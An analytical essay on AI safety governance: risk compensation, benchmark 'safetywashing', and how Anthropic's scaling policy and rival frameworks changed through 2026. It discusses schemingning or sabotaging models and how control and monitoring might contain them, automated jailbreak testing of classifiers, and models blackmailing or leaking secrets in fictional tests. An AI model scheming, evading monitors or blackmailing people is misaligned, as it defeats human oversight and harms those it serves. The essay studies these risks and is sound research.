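A safety measure can work as intended and still achieve little if people respond by being less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without compulsory safety devices such as seat belts. Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had cancelled virtually all of this benefit. He found that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

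Later studies mostly contradict the claim that the benefit disappeared. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but that the devices saved far more lives than were lost to those risks. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out that most tests had detected some extra risk-taking, but had used national or other aggregate figures, which are weak evidence about individual drivers.

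Seat-belt laws provide better evidence because American states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, with no significant sign of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

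Racing drivers may respond to safer cars differently from commuters. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973, when cars became safer and drivers became more reckless, leaving the estimated number of casualties unchanged. AI companies resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because they can turn extra safety into speed and gain on their rivals. They also impose much of the risk on other people, so they have less reason to be careful than a driver who might die in a crash.

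If a measure removes a fraction a of the risk from each use of an AI system, people cancel its benefit when they multiply that use by

1 ÷ (1 − a)

Use has to grow by only a quarter to cancel out the benefit of a measure that removes 20% of the risk, but it has to more than triple if the measure removes 70%. The worst case is a weak measure that people believe is strong. Suppose a company thinks its monitor removes 70% of the risk from AI agents, so it runs 3.3 times as many agents and expects the same total risk as before. If the monitor really removes only 20%, the total risk is about 2.7 times what it was.

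Safety frameworks partly encourage this response, since they let a company release a more dangerous model once the required safeguards are in place. That can be reasonable, because the model may also be very useful, but it makes mistakes about the safeguards more dangerous. Showing that a measure backfired would require evidence that it led the company to release a model, drop another check or give its agents more freedom, and that this added more risk than the measure removed. A system card that reports only how well the safeguard performed doesn't provide that evidence.

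### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

False assurance can also come from a measurement that has little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. Using principal component analysis, they combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighted to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in test scores.

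Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the orders are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
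|---|---|
| Understands long passages (QuALITY, used in research on overseeing AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral rules (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resists jailbreaks, prompts that people write to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
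| Does not just repeat the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They similarly criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although that part has a 76.8% correlation with capability and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison.

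An improvement on a safety benchmark still has value when scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, however it got there. But extra safety work on a problem has little value if larger models will fix it anyway. The negative correlations are more worrying because they point to problems that grew as models improved. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also produce one.

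Scores can mislead in other ways, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found when they ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 newer models. One of these, R-Judge, has a model label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

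2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. If a regulator set a pass mark of 0.65, a developer could meet it with a program that never read the records.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails still gets credit for safety. Among the 18 models with results on three of the benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

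The newer results also show that small samples are unreliable. Among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm seemed more likely to wrongly flag harmless records on R-Judge, but this relationship disappeared with 18 models. More capable models also seemed more willing to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional tests, but the correlation between capability and safety weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues added more models. The figures from *Safetywashing* come from only 26 models, all of them old, so researchers should recalculate the correlations for current models before relying on them.

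Even a benchmark unrelated to capability may leave out what matters most. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and reports that 79% score safety as pass or fail, without measuring how severe a failure is. On such a test, leaking a phone number could count the same as leaking instructions for a weapon.

### Money and talent

Misleading benchmarks can waste money as well as create false confidence. Ren and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks influence where funding and research effort go, and that researchers have an incentive to present ordinary capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. Suppose a foundation spends $4 million of its $10 million safety budget on raising TruthfulQA scores. If scores would have risen just as much with the next generation of models anyway, the spending achieved almost nothing.

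That is a plausible incentive, but Ren and colleagues do not count how many grants or researchers it has redirected. To show that an early measure diverted resources from a better one, a researcher would have to trace particular people or money and establish that the better project slowed down as a result. They would also have to consider what would have happened otherwise, since engineers hired specifically to run a classifier take nothing away from a company's audit team.

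The evidence for diversion in AI safety is therefore weaker than the evidence for misleading scores. Sometimes work on the later measure helps the early one, as when interpretability research made Anthropic's weapons classifier cheaper. A funder can check for diversion fairly easily by asking each applicant who will do the work and what those people would otherwise be doing.

### How to tell whether a measure will be hard to replace

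Before adopting an early measure, a planner can estimate the risk of lock-in by considering how hard it would be to switch, whether the rule specifies a method or an outcome, whether it expires, and who would gain from keeping it. The table compares Anthropic's weapons classifier with a hypothetical law that forbids releasing any model until licensed auditors have run one specified test on it.

| Question | Weapons classifier | Law that names a test |
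|---|---|---|
| What would switching cost? | Retraining and retesting some software | A new law, retrained auditors and results that no longer match earlier ones |
| Does the rule name a method or an outcome? | Anthropic can use any design that stops enough attacks | It names a method |
| Does it expire? | Each new model forces engineers to retrain part of it | Only if legislators set a date |
| Who gains from keeping it? | Hardly anyone, since Anthropic pays to run it | Auditors who sell the test and developers who already pass it |

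The classifier is easy to replace, and Anthropic has already done so once. Each successful attack also gives the company a reason to change the design. Puffert describes something similar in farming, where whole districts can become locked into chemical pesticides until pests develop resistance.

There is no such pressure to replace a test for hidden goals, because models that fool it keep passing. The people who know the test best will have the most to lose from a new one. Much of what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation will presumably go into access and general skills, which would remain useful with a new test. But firms that train thousands of auditors in one procedure will want to keep using it.

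Legislators could reduce this risk by separating the lasting duty from the method used to meet it. The law could permanently require developers to admit outside auditors and publish the audit results, while the requirement to use a particular test expired every two years. If the whole law expired, a busy legislature might accidentally let the protection disappear.

A rule that is easy to improve is usually also easy to weaken. Companies can already rewrite their own safety frameworks, and a regulator under pressure might replace a demanding test with a convenient one. The law could therefore keep an existing test in force until a trial, run by people who sell neither test, shows that the replacement catches at least as many planted problems.

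## What the companies' safety frameworks show, 2023 to 2026

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Comparing the versions shows which safeguards the company promised, how close each one was to working at the time, and what the company eventually deployed. These versions are the best record we have of whether a company can get a safety measure ready sooner by promising it.

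### Promising a safeguard before it exists

Safety frameworks mostly consist of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have the stronger safeguards it promised in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, trains it further. This spares the company from paying for protection against abilities that no model has yet, but the company may promise a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

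The promise is then supposed to act as a forcing function, meaning that it pushes the company to get a safeguard ready in time. If a model can't launch without a working classifier, managers have a strong reason to give the classifier team the staff and computing power it needs. Anthropic lists this among the original aims of its policy.

A promise works as a forcing function only while keeping it costs the company less than changing it. Suppose each month of delay costs a company $500 million in sales, and breaking its promise would cost it $3 billion in lost trust. If the company cares only about money, it will wait up to six months for a late safeguard. It will keep its promise if the safeguard is two months late, which costs $1 billion, but rewrite it if the safeguard needs another three years, which would cost $18 billion. We should therefore expect promises to work for measures that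 are nearly ready but not for distant ones, unless somebody outside the company can enforce them.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic based the structure of the policy's first version on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

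Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards in detail. Leading experts would attack each model for at least dozens of hours per dangerous subject. Classifiers or similar tools would scan for misuse, and the company or its customers would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Security would be strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and governments could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic expected to need these safeguards within a year or two.

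Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy left ASL-4 almost undefined. It compared the exercise to building an airplane while flying it, and promised to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 security would have to exceed that of the strongest technology companies, which would probably take new research and several years of planning. It also expected to need enough progress in interpretability, training and testing to make an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine its safety measures. The policy conceded that such evidence was generally impossible to provide in 2023. The accompanying announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, also gave interpretability as an example of a method that ASL-4 might require but that researchers had not yet worked out.

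Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause or delay.

To notice danger early enough to pause, the company planned to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would start. If the danger starts at 60 units, for example, the warning comes at 10. A model tested just below 10 units gives no warning, but the next test comes just below 40, which still leaves time to stop.

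### The safeguards that arrived

This testing scheme was one of the first parts to fail. When Anthropic reviewed its first year in October 2024, it found that its tests in one subject had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that no available technique could predict the margin with confidence. The company had promised this measurement before it knew how to make it, and it dropped the figure. It also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and concluding that frequent deadlines led to rushed work. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

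The ASL-3 safeguards did better. In the same month, Anthropic published a plan with four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, slower classifiers that review them afterwards, and procedures to find and block new attacks. It said many of the security controls were already in use. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after first promising them, and later described the cost as reasonable.

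Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. This is the best evidence that forcing functions work, but in 2023 the company was already using a classifier to spot harmful prompts and answers, according to its first policy. Its engineers had to make a familiar tool much stronger, which is a very different job from inventing a way to read a model's goals.

Anthropic also loosened some of its requirements shortly before they took effect. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on 31 March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. The company explained that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. So it activated ASL-3 without the ASL-4 tests it had promised to define first.

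On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The list now left out all sophisticated insiders, where before it had left out only the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that weapons risks came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That argument is sensible about weapons, but Anthropic was facing a deadline in spring 2025, and it responded partly by improving its safeguards and partly by lowering the standard they had to meet. The May version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also provided for interim measures in case the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready.

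### The safety case that nobody could make

By 2024 Anthropic's researchers were trying to work out what an affirmative case might look like. One of them, Roger Grosse, published three sketches of a safety case for ASL-4 models, which the forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* summarises. The first relied on interpretability, and another relied on control, which means restricting and monitoring a model that may be hostile. The last examined whether training had given the model any incentive to sabotage its developers. Grosse acknowledged that none "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

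A passage quoted in the discussion of the sketches describes how Anthropic might check its method by having one team build a misaligned model and try to get it past the tests. Bowman later recommended a very similar trial for his "bumpers". It is still unclear how well Anthropic's checks would do.

By 2025, Anthropic's policy formally required an affirmative case anyway. The requirement would apply if a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

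In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice exercise, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models in use in summer 2025. They judged the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". According to a summary of Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and examined nine ways a model might cause a catastrophe. Bowman also concluded that the usual structure for arguing that a model is safe, which treats ability, alignment and control as three separate pillars, did not suit current models.

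The pilot showed that a company can write a serious safety case about misalignment without a reliable interpretability audit if it accepts a weaker conclusion. It also showed how much work this takes.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a sabotage report for the model as a precaution. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

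The new threshold corresponds to the previous next level up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case for models that cross it. The company now recommends that the whole industry make "a strong argument" at that point, and its own regular risk reports may include some of the same material. But Anthropic dropped the promise that most needed a mature audit just when it was struggling to show that the promise did not yet apply.

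### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

One of Anthropic's three main reasons for version 3.0 was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that an amateur could use the model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

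When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. That was enough to protect its own products. But the company had also hoped that each crossed threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, and the possibility that a model has crossed one is a weak argument for that.

Slow government action was another reason. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But Anthropic had hoped governments would do more by the time models became this capable, and it thought American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

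Anthropic also argued that a single company could not provide some of the later safeguards. Its example was SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, which RAND had called "currently not possible". If RAND is right, Anthropic could not have reached SL5 alone under any deadline.

However, Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as giving up SL4, not SL5. The old policy's security standard for ASL-4 corresponded to SL4, which would protect a model's weights against theft by states. Version 3.0 moved SL4 from the company's commitments to its recommendations for the industry. RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is impossible, so the argument for dropping SL4 has to rest on cost and competition.

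In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do.

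The company still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case that worries most people.

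### Did Anthropic break its word?

Some critics think so. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar charge before version 3.0. It reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said voluntary governance works, but only for a time. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a newsletter article about the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie, but its author is worried that Anthropic still dropped the commitment once it became a disadvantage.

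Anthropic had always reserved some room to change course. Its 2023 policy allowed the board to approve amendments, and said the company might loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards disaster. Williams and Freund describe how the second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. But the broader exception was in a footnote, and many people understood the promise to pause as binding.

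Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", and he acknowledges that readers could easily have got the impression that it had been doing so.

Anthropic broke no commitment in the narrow sense that it followed its own procedure for changing the policy and had not declared that a pause was due. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hardest, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when that time seemed to be approaching. People who had relied on the promise have good reason to feel misled.

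Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise and explaining why was the best of Anthropic's three options. If the company had kept the promise and paused, it would, by its own account, have lost its place at the frontier. Keeping the promise but using the exception would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. The old policy had also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

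They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They suggest commitments Anthropic could easily have made unconditionally, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

I put more weight than they do on the effects of the rewrite. It is better for a company to openly withdraw a promise it doesn't intend to keep, but the most demanding safeguards now have no deadline, and no particular company has to build them.

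### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It set two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model rated High needed safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needed them during development. OpenAI described the safeguards for High in fairly close detail but left most of those for Critical for later.

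The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and added harmful manipulation. The company proposed to start by monitoring the written reasoning of models that might deceive their developers. It left for future research how to handle models that could reason in ways a monitor would miss.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had therefore specified the safeguards they would need soon and left later ones open, as Anthropic did in 2023. Both had also made allowances for competition. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind presented some of its protections as recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite brought it closer to its competitors in this respect.

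### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic introduced its threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced both parts in February 2026, clarified the replacement in April and revised it again in July. The company acknowledges in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, models' effective scale normally grows by a factor of 9 and would grow by a factor of 81 at double the rate.

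On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The statements can both be true because the system card covers a single model, while the filing relies on a forecast.

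It makes sense to take a forecast into account, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

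Meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, central records of AI development, alignment assessments that use interpretability, better attack testing and risk reports with outside review. It does not require Anthropic to stop anything. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that a model able to give a massive boost to AI development would belong at ASL-4, where the company would have had to pause if safeguards were missing.

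### How Anthropic has graded its own goals

Most of those measures also appear in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its progress publicly. By late October it had closed five of the original goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records their wording and results.

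The clearest success was in testing the weapons classifiers. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding attacks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. It was moderately confident of having one by January 2027 and finished in October 2026. The automated system attacked three generations of biological weapons classifiers with eight questions each. It beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The system is very useful for testing, but attackers might use a similar one to get past the classifiers.

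Two of Anthropic's goals were mainly about writing documents. The company finished an internal report on data retention three days early, then decided not to set a follow-up goal. It counted a set of policy proposals as complete by 8 July; the target was 1 July.

Anthropic chose two security projects on schedule in April. One was to explore how the company could work under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside world. In May it moved the deadline for this project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more urgent security improvements. By then it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. In October it graded the project as "broadly achieved". The company had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon, but had done little on physical security.

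The other project was to verify that a model's answers come from the intended weights, so that the company would notice if an intruder had altered the model. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its live systems. During this work, it began signing all its internal model traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault.

The alignment goal went worst. Besides the assessments that draw on interpretability, Anthropic had planned to check its training data regularly and to make a thorough attempt to break its own safety arguments. In October it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal without a replacement while it considers which alignment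 goals would be most effective.

Three weeks later, Anthropic declared that it had met the AI-research threshold. Its goal of keeping central records of its development work was not due until January 2027, according to its current roadmap. The policy still calls for alignment assessments, and the company still does them, but it no longer has a dated public goal for improving them.

### What the promises achieved

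The table compares the main promises with what followed. The entry on state hackers began as a guess in 2023 and became a commitment in later versions.

| Measure promised | Date | Readiness then | What Anthropic deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against catastrophic misuse | September 2023 | A simpler classifier was in use | Stronger classifiers, from May 2025 |
| Security against non-state hackers | September 2023 | Work had started | ASL-3 security, from May 2025, with more insiders excluded |
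| ASL-4 tests, defined before any ASL-3 model | September 2023 | Nobody had designed them | Nothing under this promise, which it dropped in March 2025 |
| Security against state hackers | Sketched in September 2023 | Needed new research and years of planning | Some prototypes; the full standard is now an industry recommendation |
| Affirmative case about misaligned goals | In force by 2025 | Sketches, none fully successful | Risk reports with more modest conclusions |
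| Automated attack testing that matches the bug bounty | February 2026 | A promising technical plan | A working system, in October 2026 |
| Alignment assessments that use interpretability | February 2026 | Similar but less complete practices | Continued assessments; it retired the goal in October 2026 |

Anthropic delivered the measures that were nearly ready when it promised them. It dropped or weakened those that were far from ready, or replaced them with more modest ones. This fits the idea that a deadline can speed up engineering but can't force a scientific breakthrough.

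The same pattern could have arisen even if the promises had no effect. Measures close to readiness also tend to be cheaper, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep its products out of a weapons scandal, so it might have built the classifiers anyway. Other companies have built similar ones, either because their own frameworks required it or because any large AI company would eventually want them.

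Competition could also explain the abandoned promises. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February 2026, 12 days before it published version 3.0. The timing doesn't prove that investors influenced the policy, but with so much money at stake, Anthropic had more to lose from a pause than it did in 2023. Politics may have mattered too. If governments had required SL4 of every frontier developer, Anthropic could have kept that commitment without falling behind, and the distant measures might have fared better.

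Another reason the roadmap is weak evidence is that Anthropic chooses goals it considers "ambitious, yet achievable". A company that promises only what it expects to achieve will keep most of its promises, whether or not promising changes what it does.

Seven measures from one company are also a small sample, and several of them overlap. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from Anthropic, which sets the goals, grades the results and decides what to publish. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Embedded evaluators could learn more by checking whether teams gained staff or computing power after the company made a promise, and whether similar work without a public deadline moved more slowly.

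When a safety measure is far from ready, a company can at least promise an achievable step toward it. Anthropic could not credibly promise to keep out the world's best hackers by September 2026, but it could promise a prototype that checks where a model's answers come from, and it built one.

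## Slowing AI development or speeding safety research

Companies and governments can try to change which safety measures are ready in time. If a reliable audit is five years away and AI that badly needs one is three years away, developers could delay that AI by two years, or researchers could finish the audit two years sooner. Delaying the AI would require AI companies to give up money and influence, while finishing the audit sooner depends on how much faster research can go.

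### Whether a strong safety case can come in time

A high-assurance safety case is a thorough argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a target of keeping the total chance of such a catastrophe below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He gave a company less than a 20% chance of producing a case that strong if, within four years, it built AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work.

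The main difficulty is showing that the model isn't secretly scheming against its developers. Greenblatt considered a case in which the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models were all reassuring, which he thought had perhaps a 15% chance of happening. He would still put the chance of scheming at about 3% in that case. Lowering it to 0.25% takes further evidence, which the company would have to be about 13 times as likely to see if the model were not scheming as if it were.

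A clean audit could in principle provide that evidence. If an audit never raises false alarms, it has to catch 12 of every 13 scheming models, or 92%, for a clean result to be 13-to-1 evidence against scheming. An audit that catches 15%, like the best result with Anthropic's tool for translating activations, provides about 1.2-to-1 evidence and lowers the 3% to 2.6%.

The company could instead argue that its restrictions and monitoring would stop a scheming model from doing harm. Greenblatt thought there was a 40% chance that no company could cut the risk tenfold this way and stay competitive, and a 25% chance that none could even cut it fourfold. He also thought this argument would need SL5 security, which he expected no company to reach in time.

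These numbers are personal judgements, and Greenblatt accepts that estimates of scheming depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. Someone four times as optimistic would start from 0.75% in the favourable case and need evidence worth only 3 to 1. That is still much more than a clean result from today's audits would provide.

The target is also open to dispute. Greenblatt chose 0.25% as a level at which a company could more or less acceptably continue without further delay, and he has some sympathy for 1%. He thinks a case for 5% would be more achievable, though it would probably still need SL5. If a company will proceed regardless, he would usually prefer that it publish a frank estimate of the risk. He is also less keen on tests that could support a safety case but wouldn't change what anyone did if the results were bad.

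His four years run until January 2029, so it's too early to judge the forecast. Anthropic's experience fits it so far. Anthropic reached only a modest conclusion in its practice safety case, and later withdrew its promise of an affirmative case for more capable models.

Greenblatt also expected that no company would hold back alone just because it couldn't make a strong case. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

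He did not foresee how much companies would talk about slowing down. In early 2025 he wrote that few had ever publicly said it might be a good idea. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei's call for a slowdown followed in September.

### Whether a careful company should stop alone

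Greenblatt thought a company notably more responsible than its competitors would often be right not to pause. A pause might have to last many years, which would cause the company to fall behind the frontier. It would then have no leading models to use against the risks from other companies' AI.

Suppose a careful company's AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, its rivals' AI has a 40% chance, and the careful company has an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 30% if the careful company continues and 40% if it stops. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses the same 20% and 40% to explain why Anthropic asks everyone to slow down but won't stop alone. He also says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%, which is 60 to 100 times Greenblatt's target.

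The argument assumes that rivals would be just as hasty without the careful company. If its departure eased the pressure on them enough to lower their risk to 28%, it should stop, because 28% is less than 30%. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem. He thinks that a leading company can do more to spread good safety practices through the industry, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. The size of that speedup is hard to estimate, and the managers of a leading company have an obvious interest in a low figure.

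### When a delay buys safety

A delay reduces risk only if something useful happens during it. Researchers could spend a year's pause improving audits of existing models, but some of their work may need the more capable models that the pause prevents. If the pause halves the speed of safety research, a year's pause produces as much progress as six months at the normal rate.

Rivals' behavior matters even more. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for a year while the others carry on. Dangerous AI then arrives only three months later, and a company that didn't pause builds it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So even if every American company paused, they could not count on delaying dangerous AI by more than that unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

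Delay could also lead to deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this in a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He considered only the interests of people already alive, many of whom will die of diseases or old age that superintelligence might cure. For them, he wrote, building it is more like surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

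A rough calculation illustrates this way of counting. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, and that dying before it arrives is as bad as being killed by it. If the risk of it going badly is 20% today, a one-year delay is worthwhile if research lowers that risk to less than about 19.4%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, people should wait eleven years, until the risk is about 6%. If it removes only a hundredth each year, they shouldn't wait at all.

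One critic objected that Bostrom's assumptions settle the answer in advance. If nothing matters except how long today's people live, and only AI can greatly extend their lives, then humanity should obviously accept an enormous risk. But people also care about what happens after they die, the critic argued, and governments make plans for nuclear waste that cover hundreds of years. The critic also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without saying that they depend on its assumptions. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such long-term concerns than on the current population, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a position without endorsing it.

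The critic is right that the result depends heavily on the assumption. If humanity's future counts for 100 times as much as everyone alive today, lowering the risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the first year of waiting in the calculation above. The speed of safety research still matters on this view, because waiting for research that achieves nothing would cause deaths.

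### Anthropic's delays in 2026

In November, Amodei announced three ways Anthropic was holding back its own systems. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

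The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group expects the 14-day wait to postpone them for longer, provided that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research.

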